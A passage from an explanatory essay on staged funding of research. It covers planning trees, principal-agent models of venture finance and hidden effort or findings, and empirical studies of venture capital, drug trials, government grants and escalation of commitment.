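A tree of choices shows how the gap can grow. Suppose the tree is 100 levels deep and has 100 branches at each point. Each branch independently has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The planner can probe all the branches at each point along one route from the root, but can keep only branches that lie on a single route.

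An adaptive planner probes the 100 branches at the root, follows one worth 1 if any exists, and repeats this at each later decision point. At least one branch is worth 1 about 63 per cent of the time, so the planner collects about 63 on average over the 100 decision points. A planner who must choose the route in advance can expect only 1 from the 100 branches along it. Probing the side branches adds at most 1 more, because keeping a side branch means leaving the chosen route. The adaptive planner can expect to collect more than 30 times as much, and a wider and deeper tree would increase the ratio.

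Such a tree needs an enormous number of branches, so the gap grows slowly with the number of items, n. When every item is worth either 0 or 1, the largest gap under general constraints grows roughly as log n. Rubinstein and Singla proved in 2026 that it grows roughly as log² n when values can differ more widely, which matches the known upper limit apart from much smaller factors. Their construction stacks trees in layers, with the most valuable items at the top, so an adaptive planner can settle the largest choices first and then explore only the smaller ones still compatible with them.

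The size of the gap depends on the constraints on what the planner may keep. If the planner may keep any three of the probed items, or one of each type, the gap stays below a fixed number, even under complicated limits on probing. In those problems, a good result makes other items less necessary but rarely makes them unusable. In the tree, choosing one branch rules out everything beyond the other 99, so a planner who cannot see the results before choosing will almost always end up in the wrong part.

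## How well do staged programmes work when people run them?

The rules so far assume that one person pays for the work, sees the results and stops when stopping is best. In most staged programmes, the funder and the person doing the work are different people. A researcher who has spent an instalment without success knows better than the funder what went wrong, but usually still wants the next instalment.

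### Paying someone not to waste the money

*Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, 1997 working paper, published in a journal in 1998) sets out the basic model. An entrepreneur with no money has a project that may be good or bad, and an investor funds it in instalments. An instalment spent on the project can bring success only if the project is good. The entrepreneur can also keep the instalment, and the investor cannot tell whether it was spent or kept. Keeping the money can also represent working less hard.

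In the earlier breakthrough example, each stage costs 1 and gives a workable approach a 20 per cent chance of a breakthrough worth 20. A planner who starts at even odds that the approach is workable and does the work personally should stop after five failures. An investor who hires a researcher has to recover 1 per stage on average, and the researcher must also expect at least 1 from doing the work, or they would do better to keep the instalment. Each stage therefore has to be worth at least 2 instead of 1. The first stage is worth exactly 2, but after one failure the next is worth only 1.78, so the investor stops funding the project. The project's expected gain falls from 2.54 to 1.

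In general, let R be the value of success, and let c be the cost of an instalment divided by the chance that it brings success if the project is good. Funding should continue until the probability that the project is good falls to c/R. If the investor has to break even on every instalment, funding cannot continue once that probability is below 2c/R. In the example, these limits are 25 and 50 per cent.

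An investor who can commit to a long contract may be able to fund more stages by taking a larger share of early successes and accepting losses on later stages. But the promise of later money gives the researcher a reason to delay. A researcher who keeps today's instalment without doing the work can still do it tomorrow, and knows that today's lack of success reveals nothing about the project, while the investor takes it as bad news. The investor therefore has to offer a larger reward to make working now the better choice.

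If the breakthrough is worth 100 instead of 20, and nobody discounts the future, the model gives these results.

| Arrangement | Stages funded if none succeeds |
|---|---|
| A planner does the work personally | 14 |
| The investor must break even on every stage | at most 10 |
| The investor commits to a long contract | 12 |

With twelve stages, the project is worth 38.2 after costs, and the researcher must receive at least 33.1 of that. The instalments add up to only 8.3 on average, so most of the reward goes towards discouraging delay. A thirteenth stage would raise the project's value to 38.4 but the researcher's minimum to 40.9, so the investor would make a loss.

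### Funders who cannot refuse the next instalment

A long-term contract helps only if the investor can keep to its terms. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, dropped the assumption that the investor can. In one version of their model, the investor can see that the entrepreneur has kept an instalment instead of spending it on the project, but cannot prove it in court. The project is still as promising as before, so the investor gains by funding it again. A threat to stop funding is therefore not credible, and the entrepreneur could live off the project indefinitely.

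At an interest rate of 10 per cent, instalments of 1 a year are worth 10 to the researcher. Even if everyone knows that the approach is workable, a year of work must be worth 4 on average: 1 to repay the investor, 1 to match what the researcher could keep, and 2 to offset the 20 per cent chance that success ends the instalments. Full-speed funding therefore requires a breakthrough worth at least 20, although any breakthrough worth more than 5 would justify the work.

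The investor's only remedy is to release money more slowly, which makes delay less rewarding. As failures make the project look worse, funding slows to a very low rate and stops at 2c/R, well before it should.

An investor who cannot see how the entrepreneur uses the money treats every failure as bad news, whatever caused it. This helps the investor because funding is then certain to end, and the entrepreneur cannot prolong it. The 2001 draft concluded that both sides do better when the investor does not watch, but the journal version, Hege and Bergemann (2005), describes a trade-off. A close relationship weakens the investor's commitment to stop, while a distant one means paying the entrepreneur more for private knowledge. A funder who monitors a project closely should therefore fix the conditions for ending it and make them hard to renegotiate.

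### Hidden effort on a visible project

*Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) models a project in which progress is partly random and a worker's effort pushes it towards a target. Both sides see the progress, but the employer can't see the effort, so it has to pay more when progress is good. The worker's pay therefore depends partly on luck, and a risk-averse worker wants compensation for that risk.

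Let effort a cost the worker φa²/2. To induce it, the employer must raise pay by φa for each unit of progress. The resulting risk costs the employer a further ηr(φa)²σ²/2, where η measures the worker's risk aversion, r is the interest rate and σ² is the variance of progress. Both costs are proportional to a², so hiding the effort has the same effect on the employer's plans as multiplying its cost by

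1 + φηrσ².

With the values that Bonatti and colleagues use in their graphs, this factor is 5. Solving their equations for those values shows that an employer who could see effort would abandon the project when it fell 1.34 units short of the target, while one who cannot see it gives up at 0.93 units. The worker's effort just before completion falls from 5.5 to 2.1 when it is hidden. Given the same luck, the project with hidden effort never finishes before the one with visible effort. If effort is hidden and the employer can also choose the target, they will choose a less ambitious one, because each further unit of progress costs more.

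Sometimes the employer can scrap a failing approach and start again with another. An employer who can't see how much effort the worker puts in will restart too quickly if the new approach would start close to the target, because restarting then replaces expensive effort. The employer can be too slow to restart if the new approach would need a lot more work and is barely worth trying.

A series of short contracts works as well as a long one for this employer, whereas Bergemann and Hege's investor needs a long-term commitment. Progress here is public, so a worker who does less today cannot secretly become more optimistic than the employer. Milestones that outsiders can check therefore make staging much easier to manage.

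### Results that only the researcher sees

Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies the opposite case, in which a scientist developing a drug may get a promising result that the firm cannot interpret. The scientist may hide the result, or claim to have one when there is none.

In Li's main example, a project has a 75 per cent chance of being good. Each period of work costs the scientist 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5 if the project is good and 0.1 if it is not. In a good project, each period also has a 10 per cent chance of producing a finding that proves it is good. A scientist with such a finding will work for a bonus of 2, because a 0.5 chance of earning it covers the cost of the work, but a scientist without one needs a larger bonus.

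If the firm could see findings, it would offer a bonus of 3.68 for a success in the first three periods and cut it to 2 as soon as the scientist made a finding. It would end the project after three periods without a finding or a success. But when only the scientist can see a finding, this plan gives the scientist a reason to hide it. After a finding in the first period, a scientist who reports it gains nothing from further work, while one who hides it and works for the higher bonus in the next two periods gains 1.26 on average.

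Li proves that no scheme is better for the firm than ignoring reports and announcing a schedule of bonuses in advance. Here the bonuses are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 in the first three periods, and 2 in every later one. After three periods with no finding or success, the scientist puts the chance of success in the next period at 0.21. A bonus of 2 then has an expected value of only 0.42, so the scientist stops. The drop in the bonus divides the project into a research stage, in which everyone works, and a development stage, in which only scientists with a finding continue, because they know the project is good.

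The chance of a finding gives people a reason to work, because someone who makes one early can work for several high bonuses knowing that the project is good. That prospect shrinks as the research stage nears its end, so the bonus for success has to rise. Research can also be shorter when the firm cannot see findings. In another of Li's examples, it lasts five periods instead of six.

Li compares this with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which uses annual progress reports to decide whether a project continues but generally sets each year's amount in advance. This fits the theory, but fixed budgets are also easier to administer, so it is weak evidence that the agency sets amounts in advance because of private findings.

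### What venture capital records show

Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, usually release their money in rounds. *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2004) studied 11 such firms' written analyses of 67 investments. Worries about entrepreneurs' behaviour, and about either side using its position to force better terms, helped to explain the contracts, but the wish to share risk did not. This supports the starting point of Bergemann and Hege's model.

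Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested the theory on a random sample of 794 companies. Investors monitored companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets and more research spending, where outsiders find it harder to judge the work and investors can recover less if it fails.

Neither study shows that staging improves results. Investors choose how to stage each company's funding, and they leave the least time between rounds for the riskiest companies. If those companies then fail more often, staging will look harmful even if it helped. Companies that receive many rounds will also look successful partly because investors had already dropped the failures. *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies* (McGrath and Nerkar, 2004) has a similar limitation. It found that drug companies' patents from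 1979 to 1995 fit the idea that firms enter new fields to keep later choices open, but it did not show whether doing so improved their results.

Evidence that investors cannot pick winners at the start gives stronger support for staging. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, examined US start-ups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55 per cent ended at a loss. Only 6 per cent returned more than five times the money invested, but these produced about half of all gross returns. Many final values were missing and had to be estimated, but the results were similar under a wide range of assumptions.

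Kerr and colleagues also obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture capital firm gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and eventual returns was 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in returns. Among a sample of individual investors in early-stage companies, the correlation was even lower.

These figures cover only companies that the investors chose to fund. The same scores might have been useful for screening out hopeless applicants, just as height may predict little about success among professional basketball players. But a funder deciding how much to give each accepted company is choosing among the same kind of companies that Kerr and colleagues studied. With a correlation of 0.1, putting most of the money into the highest scorers at the start would be a mistake.

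### Stopping too early and too late at once

When funding is staged, later rounds usually depend on new investors, and a good company may run out of money before it finds one. The single planner never faces this risk. Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, estimated how often this happens by fitting a model to the funding histories of US start-ups first funded between 2005 and 2015.

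In the model, investors release money in rounds because entrepreneurs can hide failure. Small rounds waste less money on hidden failures, but they make a company look for funding more often. Investors therefore make rounds larger when they expect new money to be scarce.

Parry estimates that about 40 per cent of the start-ups closed even though they were worth continuing, and that half of these would have been sold or listed on a stock market with continued funding. Of the start-ups that still had money from their last round, 12 per cent should already have closed. Removing both the difficulties of finding investors and hidden failure would raise the share of successful exits from 30 to 50 per cent.

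These are estimates of what would have happened to closed companies if they had received more money, which nobody can observe. Parry infers this from the number, size and timing of funding rounds, using a model in which all start-ups are alike at the beginning. If investors turned companies away because of bad news that the model leaves out, 40 per cent is too high. The finding that good projects lose funding too soon is more believable than the 40 per cent figure, since Bergemann and Hege's theory also predicts it.

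The model also suggests that public money would help in the later rounds, since funding more first stages achieves little if the successful companies cannot get a second. In Britain, where fewer start-ups reach the later rounds, Parry calculates that moving 5 per cent of venture funding from early to late rounds would increase the number of companies that grow independently by 15 per cent and reduce sales of companies before they have a commercial product by 9 per cent.

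### Drug firms with only one candidate

Clinical trials come in phases, which makes it natural for a company to decide between phases whether to drop a weak drug. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared how small and large companies made this decision. They followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. The small companies had never brought a drug to market, and many had little else in development.

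Small companies were more likely than larger ones to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second. But their second-phase results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach the third phase or win approval. This suggests that small companies applied a lower standard when deciding which drugs to advance, since better drugs would have had better results in later phases.

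The pattern was stronger in small companies with large cash reserves. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to abandon the only drug that justified the company's existence, and that those with enough cash could continue without persuading anyone else. Managers with several drugs could move staff and funds to another project. The study compares different kinds of company, and small firms may also have been less skilled at reading first-phase results. But skill alone does not easily explain the role of cash, which supports releasing money only when a project passes its next test.

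### The closest thing to a causal test

Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compares similar companies with and without funding. The US Department of Energy gives small firms grants in two phases, about $150,000 for early work such as prototypes and then up to about $1 million for further development. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and the budget determines how many receive money. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike, so a sharp difference in how they later perform is probably due to the grant.

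A first-phase grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 to 19 per cent, and also increased its patents and revenue. The effect was stronger for firms that found it harder to raise money. Howell concluded that the grants worked by paying for prototypes, not by signalling to investors that the government approved of the firm.

She found no comparable effect on venture funding from the much larger second-phase grant. This fits the idea that early money is worth more because it resolves more uncertainty, but the second-phase applicants were a selected group, since many first-phase winners never applied, including some that had already attracted private investors. The larger grant might have helped those firms more, or they might not have needed it.

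Howell's design gives good evidence that the first instalment helped the firms that received it. It does not compare staging with paying everything at once, because every winner faced the same two phases. A direct test would randomly assign similar winners to receive either the full amount immediately or the same total in instalments that depend on results.

### Do people stop at the right time?

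Even someone with no reason to mislead a funder may misjudge when to stop. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a manager dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Some students chose which division received the first $10 million, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Each student then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it.

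Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave between about $8 million and $9.5 million. A struggling division may need more money, so giving it more isn't necessarily a mistake. But students who inherited the same bad result gave much less, and Staw had assigned the roles at random, so responsibility for the first decision must have caused the difference.

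The experiment used imaginary money and each student made only one further decision, which limits what it shows about real programmes. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues (2012) combined later studies in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* and also found that people are more likely to persist when they were responsible for the original choice.

Experiments on buying information are easier to judge, because researchers can calculate the best stopping rule. In *Learning to Hesitate*, Ambroise Descamps, Sébastien Massoni and Lionel Page (2022) let participants either choose an option immediately or pay to learn more first. People bought too much information when the best rule called for little, and too little when it called for a lot. With practice, they came close to the best rule when information was relatively expensive.

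The engineer with two valves would then test too often when tests are expensive and stop too soon when they are cheap. A written threshold would help with both mistakes, but a general instruction to be more careful or more decisive would correct one and worsen the other.

A threshold won't help much if the person who started the project can explain it away. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput studied this problem outside the laboratory in *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), following 132 California banks for nine years. Banks whose senior managers had changed were more likely to set money aside for bad loans and to write them off. We would expect this if the managers who made the loans were slow to admit their mistakes. However, banks may replace managers because of bad loans, and new managers have a reason to write off too much, since they can blame the losses on their predecessors.
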